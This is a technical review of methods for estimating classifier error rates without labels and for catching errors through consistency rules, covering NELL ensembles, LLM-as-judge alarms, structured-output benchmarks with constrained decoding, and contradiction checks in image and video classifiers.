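The method takes the classifiers' outputs as given and has two sets of unknowns. One is the truth: whether each phrase really belongs to each category. The other is the error rate of each classifier in each category, which is the same for all phrases. Four "ensemble rules" connect the two:

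- If a classifier answers yes and is not making an error, the phrase belongs to the category.
- If it answers no and is not making an error, the phrase does not belong.
- If it answers yes and is making an error, the phrase does not belong.
- If it answers no and is making an error, the phrase belongs.

The links between categories add two more rules. Under mutual exclusion, a classifier is wrong if it labels a phrase a city when the phrase is truly an animal. Under subsumption, a classifier is wrong if it denies that a phrase is an animal when the phrase is truly a cat.

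Searching through every combination of true and false would take far too long for half a million phrases. The method therefore lets every truth value and error rate take any value from 0 to 1, an approach known as probabilistic soft logic. "Not P" becomes 1 − P, and "P and Q" becomes P + Q − 1, or zero if that is negative. An if-then rule holds fully when its "then" part is at least as true as its "if" part. Otherwise, the difference between the two is the shortfall. For example, if a classifier answers yes (1) and has an error rate of 0.1, the "if" part of the first ensemble rule is 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9. If the truth value for the phrase is 0.6, the shortfall is 0.3.

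The computer then looks for the truths and error rates that minimise

- the sum, over all rules and phrases, of weight × shortfall^p

where p is 1 or 2. This is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. It took at most about ten minutes on a 2013 laptop.

The choice of the exponent p can change the estimated error rate, e. Suppose the truths for 100 phrases are already settled and a classifier got 10 of them wrong. With p = 2 and equal weights, its ensemble rules contribute 10(1 − e)² + 90e², which is lowest at e = 10%, the actual error rate. With p = 1, they contribute 10(1 − e) + 90e, which is lowest at e = 0. A conference reviewer of *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* asked which exponent the model used and how its developers had set the weights.

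### The city and the animal, by hand

In a simple example, a city classifier and an animal classifier both answer yes for the phrase "Pittsburgh". C and A are the truth values for "city" and "animal", and e_C and e_A are the classifiers' error rates. With only one phrase, each error rate measures only how wrong that classifier is about Pittsburgh.

1. The ensemble rules for a yes require C to be at least 1 − e_C and at most 1 − e_C, so C = 1 − e_C. In the same way, A = 1 − e_A.
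2. Mutual exclusion requires e_C to be at least A, and e_A to be at least C.
3. Replacing A with 1 − e_A in the second step gives e_C + e_A ≥ 1.

If the values can only be 0 or 1, this means that at least one classifier is wrong. The relaxed version also allows each to be half wrong.

The method needs more evidence to tell which of the two is mistaken. Suppose a second animal classifier answers no. The method's ensemble rules require this classifier's error rate to equal A. Platanios, Poon and colleagues also describe low-weight rules that favour treating each output as correct. With p = 1, these rules add a small penalty proportional to (1 − C) + (1 − A) + A, or 2 − C. The other rules require A + C to be at most 1, so the best solution is C = 1 and A = 0, which means that Pittsburgh is a city and the first animal classifier is wrong.

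When there are many phrases, that classifier's mistake on Pittsburgh also lowers its influence on every other phrase. In the paper's illustration, one classifier gives "sparrow" a 26% probability of being a bird and another gives it 84%. The method estimates their error rates in the bird category at 57% and 9%, respectively, and the combined probability that a sparrow is a bird at 75%.

### The identifiability problem

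In the example with three classifiers, (1 − 2e₁)² was 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ could be either 0.8 or −0.8. Taking 0.8 gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, while taking −0.8 gives 90%, 80% and 70%. More unlabelled data wouldn't show which set is correct, because the classifiers would agree with one another equally often in both cases.

The ensemble rules have the same problem. Replacing every truth with its opposite and every error rate e with 1 − e turns the rule for a correct yes into the rule for a mistaken yes, and likewise for no. The total penalty doesn't change, so the truths and error rates are what statisticians call unidentifiable.

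The usual remedy is to assume that most classifiers do better than chance. The 2014 paper restricts every error rate to below 50%, and the 2016 paper starts from a prior distribution in which low error rates are more likely. The 2017 paper uses low-weight rules that favour the outputs for the same purpose. The assumption is reasonable for classifiers trained on labelled examples, but the agreements can't confirm it.

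Rules between categories can often distinguish the true solution from the swapped one. Suppose there are seven mutually exclusive categories, including "city". Pittsburgh belongs only to "city", but in the swapped solution it belongs to the other six, and every pair of those violates the exclusion rule. Subsumption rules work similarly. A dog is an animal but not a cat, so in the swapped solution it is a cat but not an animal, which violates the rule that every cat is an animal.

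The symmetry remains if there are only two categories and every phrase belongs to exactly one of them. Swapping the categories then labels every city as an animal and every animal as a city without breaking any rule. In the invoice and credit note example, the "exactly one" rule failed to detect a swap of both labels for the same reason.

### The tests on NELL

Platanios, Poon and colleagues tested the method on 553,940 noun phrases with six classifiers. The NELL-7 dataset has seven mutually exclusive categories: bird, fish, mammal, city, country, lake and river. NELL-11 adds broader ones such as "animal" and "location", and with them subsumption rules. The researchers compared the estimates with error rates calculated from the true labels:

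| Method | Error deviation, NELL-7 | Error deviation, NELL-11 | Rank deviation, NELL-7 | Rank deviation, NELL-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rules (2017) | 0.152 | 0.180 | 3.71 | 4.77 |
| Best rival in each column | 0.229 | 0.291 | 5.03 | 5.14 |
| Majority vote | 0.238 | 0.303 | 7.71 | 7.54 |
| Agreement rates (2014) | 0.260 | 0.350 | 11.4 | 11.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the estimates are "within a few percent of the true accuracy". An average deviation of 0.152 per classifier would contradict this, because the estimates would be off by 15 percentage points on average. However, the paper calls its measure a "mean absolute deviation" but defines it as an L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences, so 0.152 may be a total across classifiers.

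The rank deviations, which compare the estimated order of the six classifiers with the true one, support the second reading. The worst possible ranking reverses the true order and misplaces the classifiers by 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 18 places, or 3 on average. All the rank deviations in the table are above 3, so they must be sums. If the error deviations are sums too, the method was off by about 2.5 points per classifier on NELL-7 and 3.0 on NELL-11, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the best rival, which fits the abstract. The results for the datasets without rules fit it on either reading, with deviations of 0.004 for NELL categories and 0.038 for brain scans.

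An error of 2.5 points in the estimate is still large if the true error rate is only 5%. The 2014 method found the right order in all 15 categories of the earlier test, but on these datasets it ranked the six classifiers about as well as chance, since a random ranking of six has an expected deviation of 11.7.

It is less clear how much the rules contributed. None of the competing methods used rules, but they also differed from the new method in other ways, and the new method gave the best error estimates even on the datasets without rules. Two reviewers complained that they couldn't tell why it worked on those datasets, or why it did better than similar methods. On the NELL data without rules, a simple majority vote recovered the labels better, scoring 99.9 out of 100 against the new method's 96.5.

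### Language models as judges

AI developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and then need to know how good the grader is. *AGORA* (2026) compares its own method of combining such graders with Dawid and Skene's, which sorts answers into a fixed number of quality classes. If quality varies continuously, the assumption of fixed classes is wrong, and some of the resulting error remains no matter how many answers the graders rate.

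The assumption of independence is probably the bigger problem. In the data behind *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models typically gave the same answer to about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Gorbett and colleagues tried to use Dawid and Skene's method to set an upper bound on the rate of errors that two models share, but on film reviews the bound was usually below the true rate. The share of claim pairs in which both models accept the same claim is an upper bound that needs no assumptions. It was valid but almost useless, because its median for the models' answers was 71–94%, while the actual rate of shared errors was 2–33%.

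*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) tests only whether all the judges could meet a given standard, rather than estimating their error rates. If there is no possible answer key under which they all meet it, at least one falls short. The test doesn't assume that the judges are independent or better than chance.

The example comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare answers from two models and choose model A, model B or a tie. In 25 comparisons, GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. A panel of the benchmark's authors chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. Suppose each judge must be right on more than two thirds of the comparisons with each true label. If both judges meet this standard, the answer key can contain at most 5 As, because GPT-4 chose A only 4 times, and at most 4 ties, because it chose a tie only 3 times.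 The key can contain at most 14 Bs, because the panel chose B only 10 times. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons, so at least one judge fails the standard.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, reports a stronger result for the same data, namely that the alarm goes off for any standard above 46%. This appears to be a mistake, because there is an answer key under which both judges do much better:

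| True label | Number in the key | Panel right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Model B | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Under this answer key, each judge is right at least two thirds of the time on every label. The key also fits the published counts of how often each pair of choices occurred together, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off.

The alarm would have missed real failures. Measured against human experts' votes, GPT-4 was right on only 14% of the ties, and the panel was right on only 25% of the comparisons that model A had won. The alarm also can't identify which judge is at fault, and it never goes off when the judges make identical choices. It also assumes that each comparison has a correct answer, which is debatable here because the human experts on MT-Bench agreed with each other only about 80% of the time.

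## Benchmarks comparing valid format with correct values

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 include answer keys for structured output, so researchers can count errors instead of inferring them from agreement. Most also record whether each output fits its schema, which shows how many errors remain after schema validation. A check across fields is useful only if it finds some of these remaining errors.

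### What a schema can check

Schema validation begins with syntax, since a missing bracket or a stray comma makes the output unreadable as JSON. Besides requiring certain fields and types, a schema can restrict their values. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) gives a schema for equipment loans in which each quantity must be a whole number of at least 1. The return date must have two digits, two digits and four digits, separated by full stops, so the schema rejects "next Friday" but accepts the impossible date 99.99.2023.

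JSON Schema can express some links between fields too. Its official test suite has 45 categories, one of which covers if-then-else conditions. For example, if the invoice record has a field for the VAT category, this condition requires a rate of zero on exempt invoices:

```json
{
  "if": {
    "properties": {"vat_category": {"const": "exempt"}},
    "required": ["vat_category"]
  },
  "then": {
    "properties": {"tax_rate": {"const": 0}}
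  }
}
```

The keyword "const" stands for a fixed value. Similar conditions can require that a taxi fare belongs to the group "travel", or that a document is not both an invoice and a credit note.

This works because the developer can write down all the relevant values in advance. For the sum rule, the right total depends on the other two amounts. A developer could in theory write one condition for each pair of net amount and tax, but for amounts up to 10,000 in steps of one cent, that would take about a trillion conditions. In the programming language Python, the rule takes two lines:

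```python
def breaks_sum_rule(r):
    return round(r["net_amount"] + r["tax"], 2) != round(r["total"], 2)
```

For a record with 1,200, 240 and 1,400, this function returns "true". The order of two dates also needs code outside the schema.

### Constrained decoding step by step

A validator runs after the model has finished. Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is still writing. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe it as a loop:

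1. The software works out where the output has got to in the schema, for example just after `"total":`.
2. It lists the tokens that may come next. Here a number may begin, but a word may not.
3. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
4. The software sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the output and starts again, until it picks the token that marks the end.

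Suppose that at this point the model gives 60% to 1440, 20% to 1400 and 20% to a quotation mark, which would begin a text value, and that each amount is a single token. The software blocks the quotation mark, which raises the probability of 1440 to 75% and that of 1400 to 25%. Both the right total and the wrong one are now more likely, so some errors that any validator would have caught are replaced by wrong totals that no validator can catch.

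Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the restriction itself leads to a false value. A model is about to write 89,000, but a JSON number can't contain a comma. The software blocks the comma, so the model continues with another zero and ends up with 890000.

Their benchmark mainly measures whether the software can handle real schemas at all. It has nearly 10,000 schemas, and the researchers tested six constrained decoding systems. On GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the best system, Guidance, produced valid output for 41%. OpenAI's system did so for only 9% because it rejected the other schemas at the start, but it made no format errors on those it accepted. The Guidance project itself hosts the benchmark, and the results date from early 2025.

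### The Structured Output Benchmark

Singh and colleagues' Structured Output Benchmark, from April 2026, has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on page images and 115 on recorded meetings. Each record combines a source text, a question, a schema and the correct answer. The models received the images and recordings as checked transcripts, so the scores don't reflect mistakes in reading a scan or recognising speech. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. They work at JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall among the 21 tested.

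The main score is value accuracy, the share of values that match the answer key exactly. If an output doesn't fit the schema, all its values count as wrong. Records with complex schemas have more weight in the averages. The table shows GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score, and the model with the best value accuracy for each type of source:

| Model and source | Fits the schema | Values right | Records fully right |
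|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, all sources | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% (without meetings) |
| GLM-4.7, text | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, images | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, meetings | 86.0% | 23.7% | at most 0.9% |

Only 0.7% of GPT-5.4's records failed the schema, so almost all of its wrong values were in records that passed. The meeting transcripts were probably harder than the Wikipedia passages partly because they are about eight times as long.

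Some of these errors are harmless. One model wrote "First of December" where the answer key had "December 1st", and another gave a correct book number without the prefix "ISBN:". Exact matching counts both as wrong, along with any list whose items are in a different order from the answer key. Some schemas also require free text, such as the explanation in the record about the two directors, and two good explanations rarely have the same wording.

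Singh and colleagues also report a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words. On the meetings, it puts Gemini 2.5 Flash at 46.4% instead of 23.7%. But this score can't separate harmless differences from real errors either. In one meeting the target market was "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35". The published formula gives this false answer 57% of the credit, but gives "First of December" only 40%. The true share of wrong values is therefore uncertain, especially for the meetings.

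### Emails with known answers

Tenckhoff and colleagues, of Berlin's University of Applied Sciences, had GPT-4o write 995 emails from records whose values they already knew. The emails were of five kinds, such as sick notes and requests for IT support. The researchers then asked 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to recover the records. They compared several ways of requesting JSON. The two best both put the schema and an example in the prompt, and one of them also enforced the schema during decoding:

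| All 22 models | Prompt only | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs fully right | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Outputs that failed completely | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

The first two rows count outputs (out of 21,890), and the last two count individual errors. Enforcement almost eliminated complete failures, but the number of fully correct outputs fell slightly. Some of the additional wrong values come from outputs that would otherwise have failed completely, leaving no values to count.

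This explanation is incomplete, because some models that rarely failed also did worse. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested for comparison, made at least one error in 473 emails without enforcement and in 555 with it. Of those 555 outputs, 98% had at least one wrong value. Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that enforcement shifts the work from repairing the format to checking the meaning.

### Long documents and large schemas

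In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested six models on harder material. Their company, Contextual AI, had people extract 12,867 values by hand from 35 PDF documents, including résumés, credit agreements and companies' financial reports. For scoring, identifiers must match exactly, but a language model judges whether two names mean the same thing, and amounts may differ by 0.1%. The benchmark can therefore accept an amount that the sum rule would flag.

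Of 210 attempts, 107 produced valid JSON that fitted the schema. The models got 72.9% of the fields right in valid outputs, but only 4.6% of all fields. The lower figure mostly reflects the financial reports, which have a 369-field schema and make up 84% of all fields. No model produced a valid output for any of these reports. Many of the failures had little to do with understanding the document, since 31 outputs had a stray comma and the Claude models couldn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages.

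Constrained decoding should prevent stray commas, so Ferguson and colleagues repeated the experiment with each provider's structured output mode. The number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs when it was only part of the prompt. Accuracy could fall even where a provider accepted the schema, as it did for GPT-5 on credit agreements, from 86.9% of fields correct to 70.0%. The researchers suggest that following a large grammar may take some of the model's attention away from the document. This seems doubtful, because the software works out the permitted tokens outside the model. They also note that a model running out of space can't skip required fields.

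The published results by model add up to 844 correct fields with prompts alone and 608 in structured mode, but the drop comes from the rejected résumé schema rather than a general loss of accuracy. A company would notice that failure immediately. Résumés account for 240 of the 844 correct fields, and without them the totals are 604 with prompts alone and 608 in structured mode. On research papers, GPT-5.2 improved from 6 correct fields out of 96 to 49, while both Claude models dropped to zero.

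### Does enforcement cause wrong values?

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that enforcing a schema did more harm in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. On simple puzzles, it raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. The share that were both valid and correct hardly changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%, but the share that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Before enforcement, software could reject more than a third of the outputs because of their format. Afterwards, nearly all of that third had become wrong answers in a valid format, which a format check could not reject.

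In another of Ray's experiments, a small model turned meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries were valid with or without enforcement, but the share of correct ones fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Almost every additional error was a wrong duration. For example, someone asked for 30 minutes with Leo, and the model entered 180. A calendar program would accept this, and no other field could contradict it. If the schema had also required an end time, a contradiction might have exposed the mistake, unless the model had calculated the end time from the wrong duration.

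Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the restriction alone can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt and the preceding reasoning must be the same, the schema must permit the right answer, and answers in the wrong format must count as wrong. Then

- chance of the right answer with the restriction = chance without it / Z

At each token of the right answer, the permitted tokens have some total probability, and Z is the product of these totals. Z is never above 1, so the chance of the right answer can't fall. In the invoice example, Z is 0.8 and the chance rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

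The proof is consistent with Ray's results on the puzzles. It considers only whether an answer is right, so an unreadable answer counts the same as a wrong one that looks valid. For someone trying to detect errors, the unreadable answer is much better. The calendar result is harder to reconcile with the proof. The entries were already valid without enforcement, so the restriction should have had little to remove. Perhaps the two modes also differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the order of the fields.

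*The Format Tax* (2026) also attributes most of the accuracy loss in open-weight models to the request for a format in the prompt, whether or not software enforces that format. Letting the model reason freely before it formats its answer recovers most of the lost accuracy. Recent closed models seem to lose little.

### Newer models

In July 2026, LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software, published an unrelated benchmark with the same name as Contextual AI's. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Its scoring ignores the order of records and converts dates to a standard format before comparing them, which avoids some of the problems of exact matching. LlamaIndex's own product came first with an F-score of 95.6, ahead of OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5, at 93.6.

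Models that read the document in one pass still struggled with long documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9 on those of more than 50. The errors on long documents were mostly missing records, because systems stopped before the end of a list. A shortened list usually still fits the schema, but on an invoice the remaining line amounts would no longer add up to the stated total before tax, so a rule that checks the sum could detect the missing records.

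*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with 100 deliberately difficult artificial documents. GPT-6 Astra, working as a coding agent, reached an F-score of 96.3 but got only 59 documents completely right. Claude Opus 5.5 got the most completely right, with 61. The researchers had adjusted the documents until few or none of their pilot systems could extract them perfectly, so results should be better on ordinary invoices.

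The errors were also concentrated in a minority of documents. The 25 documents with charts and maps have an average of 54 values each, and GPT-6 Astra's F-score on them was 94.7. If it had an independent 94.7% chance of getting each value right, it would get only about 5% of documents of that size completely right, but it got 64% of them completely right.

One of the benchmark's documents, for example, contains a list of investments and several later corrections, the last of which replaces everything before it. A system that overlooks the last correction and uses the original list gets 308 of 3,986 fields wrong. But the wrong values all come from the same old table, so they may well be consistent with one another.

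### Is a well-designed schema enough?

Some of the problems above come from poor schemas or prompts. Geng and colleagues cite Will Kurt's argument that these caused the drop in accuracy that earlier researchers blamed on constrained decoding. In their own tests with a small Llama model, constrained decoding slightly improved accuracy on three reasoning tasks, for example from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues report gains of up to 17.4% when the schema also rules out impossible answers, for instance by fixing the answer's length. Developers can add permitted values, ranges and if-then conditions to a schema, each of which excludes some errors.

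But a schema has to permit every value that could be right in some document. Companies typically use one invoice schema for all their suppliers, so it must allow a total of 1,400 because some invoices really have that total. A two-hour limit would have rejected the 180-minute meeting with Leo, but also every genuine three-hour meeting. A better schema can't solve this, because whether a value is right depends on the document, which isn't part of the validator's input.

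Some good design habits make errors harder to find. Programmers often avoid storing values they can calculate from others. If the schema leaves out the total and the accounting software adds the net amount and tax, the model can't get the total wrong, but a misread net amount no longer contradicts anything. Similarly, when software enforces if-then conditions during decoding, the output can't violate them, so violations can no longer reveal errors.

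There is strong evidence that schema validation misses many errors, but not that rules across fields would catch them, because none of these benchmarks reports how many of the wrong records would have broken such a rule. That proportion probably varies a lot between schemas. Tenckhoff and colleagues' support tickets contain a name, an employee number, a description, a severity and a date, and no obvious rule links any of these. The record about the two directors, by contrast, has a field whose value follows from the others. Singh and colleagues have released their models' outputs together with the answer key, so a researcher could write rules for the schemas that have such fields and measure the rules' recall.

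## Contradictions in image and video classifiers

Computer vision researchers have directly measured how often a system's outputs contradict one another. Their systems usually assign one object in a picture any labels that apply from a fixed set, such as "traffic light" and "red". Each label is a yes-or-no field, and the values for one object form a record. Most of this work dates from before 2025 and uses networks trained for a single task.

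### 243 rules for road scenes

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added rules to an existing collection of 22 street videos, each about eight minutes long. Each road user or traffic light has a box around it and labels from a set of 41, of which 10 describe what it is, 19 what it is doing and 12 where it is.

Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together, such as a red and a green light. Two rules require a label: every box must contain some agent (a road user or a traffic light), and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. Most of the others restrict which agents can perform an action. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels, or about two in a million.

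The researchers wrote the rules by hand and kept only those that every human label in the data satisfied. They dropped the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the camera, because some incorrect human labels violated it. They kept a false rule, that a cyclist cannot brake. It probably met this test because the label "brake" refers to a vehicle's brake lights, so nobody had applied it to a bicycle.

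Giunchiglia and colleagues then ran six video models. Each model gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and a label applies if its score exceeds a threshold that the user chooses. More than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule at a threshold of 0.1, and 99% did at a threshold of 0.9.

### Why the contradiction rate rises with the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a model gives a box around a traffic light scores of 0.8 for "traffic light", 0.7 for "red", 0.4 for "green" and less than 0.1 for every other label.

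| Threshold | Labels that apply | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | traffic light, red, green | red and green exclude each other |
| 0.5 | traffic light, red | none |
| 0.9 | none | no agent; no location |

Raising the threshold can only remove labels, so it cannot create a clash between two labels that exclude each other. The increase from 90% to 99% must therefore come from missing labels. A box with no labels breaks exactly two rules, and most predictions in the study broke roughly two, so most of the contradictions were probably boxes for which no label scored high enough.

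A detector of this type considers many candidate boxes, about 67,000 per training step in a follow-up paper, *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024). Most candidates contain no road user or traffic light, so they should have no labels. The researchers had checked their rules only on boxes that people had drawn around real objects. If the 90% includes the empty candidates, many of the flags are false alarms, and the result could be much less worrying than it seems.

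Some of the contradictions were real mistakes. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows one model's output for the same traffic light in two consecutive frames. In the first frame the light is red, and in the next it is both red and green. The second prediction must be wrong because it breaks the rule, but the rule doesn't determine which colour to remove. When a label is missing, there are even more candidates, since any of the ten agents could be the right one. A check that flags 99% of the records also gives a reviewer almost no help in deciding which to look at first.

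The contradiction rate was also a poor guide to which model was better. In the road study, the most accurate model broke more rules than the least accurate one. In a medical example from the 2023 article, separate classifiers predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk can't fall as the period gets longer. Two types of classifier broke this rule for about 20% of patients and two others for over 99%, yet the type with the fewest violations was the least accurate at five years. Even a tiny dip in predicted risk counts as a violation, which helps explain the high rates.

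### What correction did to accuracy

Giunchiglia and colleagues also corrected the road predictions in two ways so that they satisfied every rule. One method changed as few labels as possible, as Fellegi and Holt proposed for census forms. The other also weighted each label by the model's past accuracy on it, multiplied by the model's confidence in the current answer.

The table shows mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a model ranks right detections above wrong ones. Each correction uses the threshold that worked best for it.

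| Model | No correction | Fewest changes | Weighted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 29.86 | 30.15 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 30.09 | 30.51 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 29.39 | 29.82 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.51 | 28.86 |

Repairing contradictions with the fewest changes lowered accuracy for all six models. When a light is labelled both red and green, removing either colour is a single change, so the method gives no basis for choosing the right one. It does worse with a box that has no labels. The smallest repair under these rules is to label the box a traffic light, because any other agent would also need a location and an action. The weighted method can remove the colour with the lower score, and it never reduced accuracy, but it needs the correct labels to estimate how reliable each predicted label is.

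Both methods cut the contradiction rate from over 90% to zero, but accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points. Almost all the errors that count against accuracy must therefore have remained, in records that now broke no rule.

Adding a penalty for broken rules during training raised the best model's score from 30.78 to 31.78 but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule. The follow-up found that such penalties help most when labels are scarce. With a fifth of the labelled data, the best version of the penalty raised the score from 26.81 to 30.76. With all the data, only one of three versions helped, raising the score by one point.

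### Beards and goatees

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each face. A model trained on it predicts "no beard" and "goatee" separately, so it can return both. *LogicNet* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports similar contradictions in the human labels, including 235 images with both "mustache" and "no beard" (CelebA counts a mustache as a beard) and 1,503 with both "bald" and "receding hairline".

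Another 139 images were labeled neither "male" nor "no beard", which would mean they show women with beards. Together, these three contradictions cover at most 1,877 images. After Wu and colleagues cleaned the labels, 63,557 images had at least one label that differed from the original. Contradictions probably pointed to only a small fraction of the doubtful labels, although some of the changes reflect stricter definitions and there were other rules besides these three.

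Wu and colleagues measured how contradictions affect accuracy by scoring several models twice, the second time counting contradictory predictions as wrong. On the cleaned CelebA test images, the second score was about 4 points lower on average. The drop was much larger on FH37K, which has 37,565 images and 22 detailed attributes for facial hair and baldness. Its rules require exactly one answer in some groups of attributes. For example, the beard area must be clean-shaven, chin only, side to side or not visible.

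| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Contradictions count as wrong | Same, after filling in missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.23% | 48.50% | 80.14% |
| MOON | 86.21% | 40.25% | 42.59% |
| LogicNet | 83.65% | 71.55% | 78.28% |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on attributes that are present and the accuracy on those that are absent. With standard training, accuracy on absent attributes fell from 94.72% to 54.59%, which suggests that roughly 40% of the faces had a prediction that broke a rule.

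The last column separates contradictions caused by missing answers from those caused by attributes that exclude each other. Wu and colleagues added a program that supplies an answer when a group has none. This restored all the lost accuracy for the standard method, so nearly all its violations were missing answers, as they probably were in the road videos. The program barely helped MOON, which gives more weight to rare attributes during training and so answers yes more often. MOON's predictions tended to contain attributes that exclude each other, which supplying an extra answer can't fix.

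A large drop in the second column means that many labels that were right on their own belonged to records that broke a rule. When a record has both "no beard" and "goatee", for example, one of the two labels is usually right, but both are counted as wrong. A large drop therefore doesn't mean that contradictions caught many wrong labels.

LogicNet, the researchers' own method, trains a second network to recognise contradictory labels, using human labels that a program has deliberately corrupted. The classifier then learns to produce labels that the second network classifies as consistent. LogicNet's accuracy fell the least when contradictions counted as wrong, although MOON's accuracy was higher without that rule.

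### Checks across the frames of a video

Video is another source of rules, because objects rarely change much from one moment to the next. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) introduced software that lets programmers write such rules in a few lines of code. A "model assertion" is any function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a suspected error is, with zero meaning no error was found.

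For many common checks, the developer only has to specify three things:

- an identifier, which tells the software which outputs concern the same thing
- the attributes that should stay the same for that identifier
- a time threshold T, in seconds, for how quickly something may plausibly appear and disappear

A research group analysed ten years of television news by detecting faces every three seconds. The identifier is the person's name, and the attributes are gender and hair colour. If the system describes a presenter's hair in four successive frames as brown, brown, blond and brown, the software flags the inconsistency and suggests the most common value, brown, for the third frame. This works only if the majority is right. If the hair was brown but the system had called it blond in three of the frames, the software would suggest changing the one correct value.

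In a street video without readable number plates, the software gives each car an identifier that stays the same as the car moves. If a car disappears from the output and reappears within T seconds, the detector has probably missed it in between. For heart recordings, T is 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least that much signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A model that switches from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds triggers a flag.

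Kang and colleagues sampled 50 flags from each of six checks and examined them by hand:

| Check | Flags with an error in the model's output | Flags with an error in the output or identifier |
|---|---|---|
| News: a person's attributes change | 100% | 100% |
| Heart: diagnosis switches back and forth | 100% | 100% |
| Street: car flickers out of view | 96% | 100% |
| Street: car appears only briefly | 88% | 100% |
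| Vehicles: three boxes overlap heavily | 100% | – |
| Self-driving: camera and laser scanner disagree | 98% | – |

The difference between the columns comes from flags where the software had matched the wrong objects and the model's output was correct. A perfect score on 50 flags is compatible with a true precision of about 94%. The news group already knew that the 50 hours of footage it supplied were problematic, so precision might be lower on ordinary footage. Kang and colleagues did not measure recall, and a car that the model misses in every frame would never trigger a flag.

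The model made some of the errors with high confidence. In the street video, the most confident errors ranked around the 94th percentile of all detections by confidence, so a reviewer who checked only uncertain detections would have missed them.

The researchers then used flagged data for retraining. In one experiment they replaced the suspicious outputs with the software's suggestions, so nobody had to label anything new:

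| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in street video (mean average precision) | 34.4 | 49.9 |
| Vehicles for self-driving (mean average precision) | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Heart rhythm (accuracy) | 70.7% | 72.1% |

The street detector was first trained on still photographs, then on 1,000 frames from the same street where the researchers tested it. Of those frames, 750 had been flagged. Part of the detector's large gain may come simply from training on footage from that street, regardless of how much the flagging helped. For self-driving, the corrections came from a laser scanner model that also needed labelled scenes for its training.

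Another experiment used the flags only to choose which frames people would label. On the street video, this reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than choosing frames at random or by the model's uncertainty. On heart recordings, which had only one check, it generally did about as well as choosing by uncertainty or slightly better.

### Depth, shape and shading

The rules so far are either satisfied or broken. In *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2020) measured how much the outputs of different networks disagreed when each network predicted a different physical property of the same photograph, such as the distance to each point, the direction each surface faces, or the shading. For example, one network's output might indicate a ball where another's indicates a flat surface.

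Nobody wrote rules linking these properties. Zamir and colleagues trained further networks to convert one property into another, for example distances into surface directions. To check the predicted surface directions in a photograph, their method works as follows:

1. One network predicts the surface directions straight from the photograph.
2. Other networks predict distance, shading and so on, and the conversion networks turn each of these into surface directions.
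3. The method measures how far each converted version differs from the direct prediction.
4. It subtracts the average difference for that conversion across the dataset and divides by the standard deviation, so that an unreliable conversion doesn't dominate.
5. The average of these adjusted differences is the "consistency energy".

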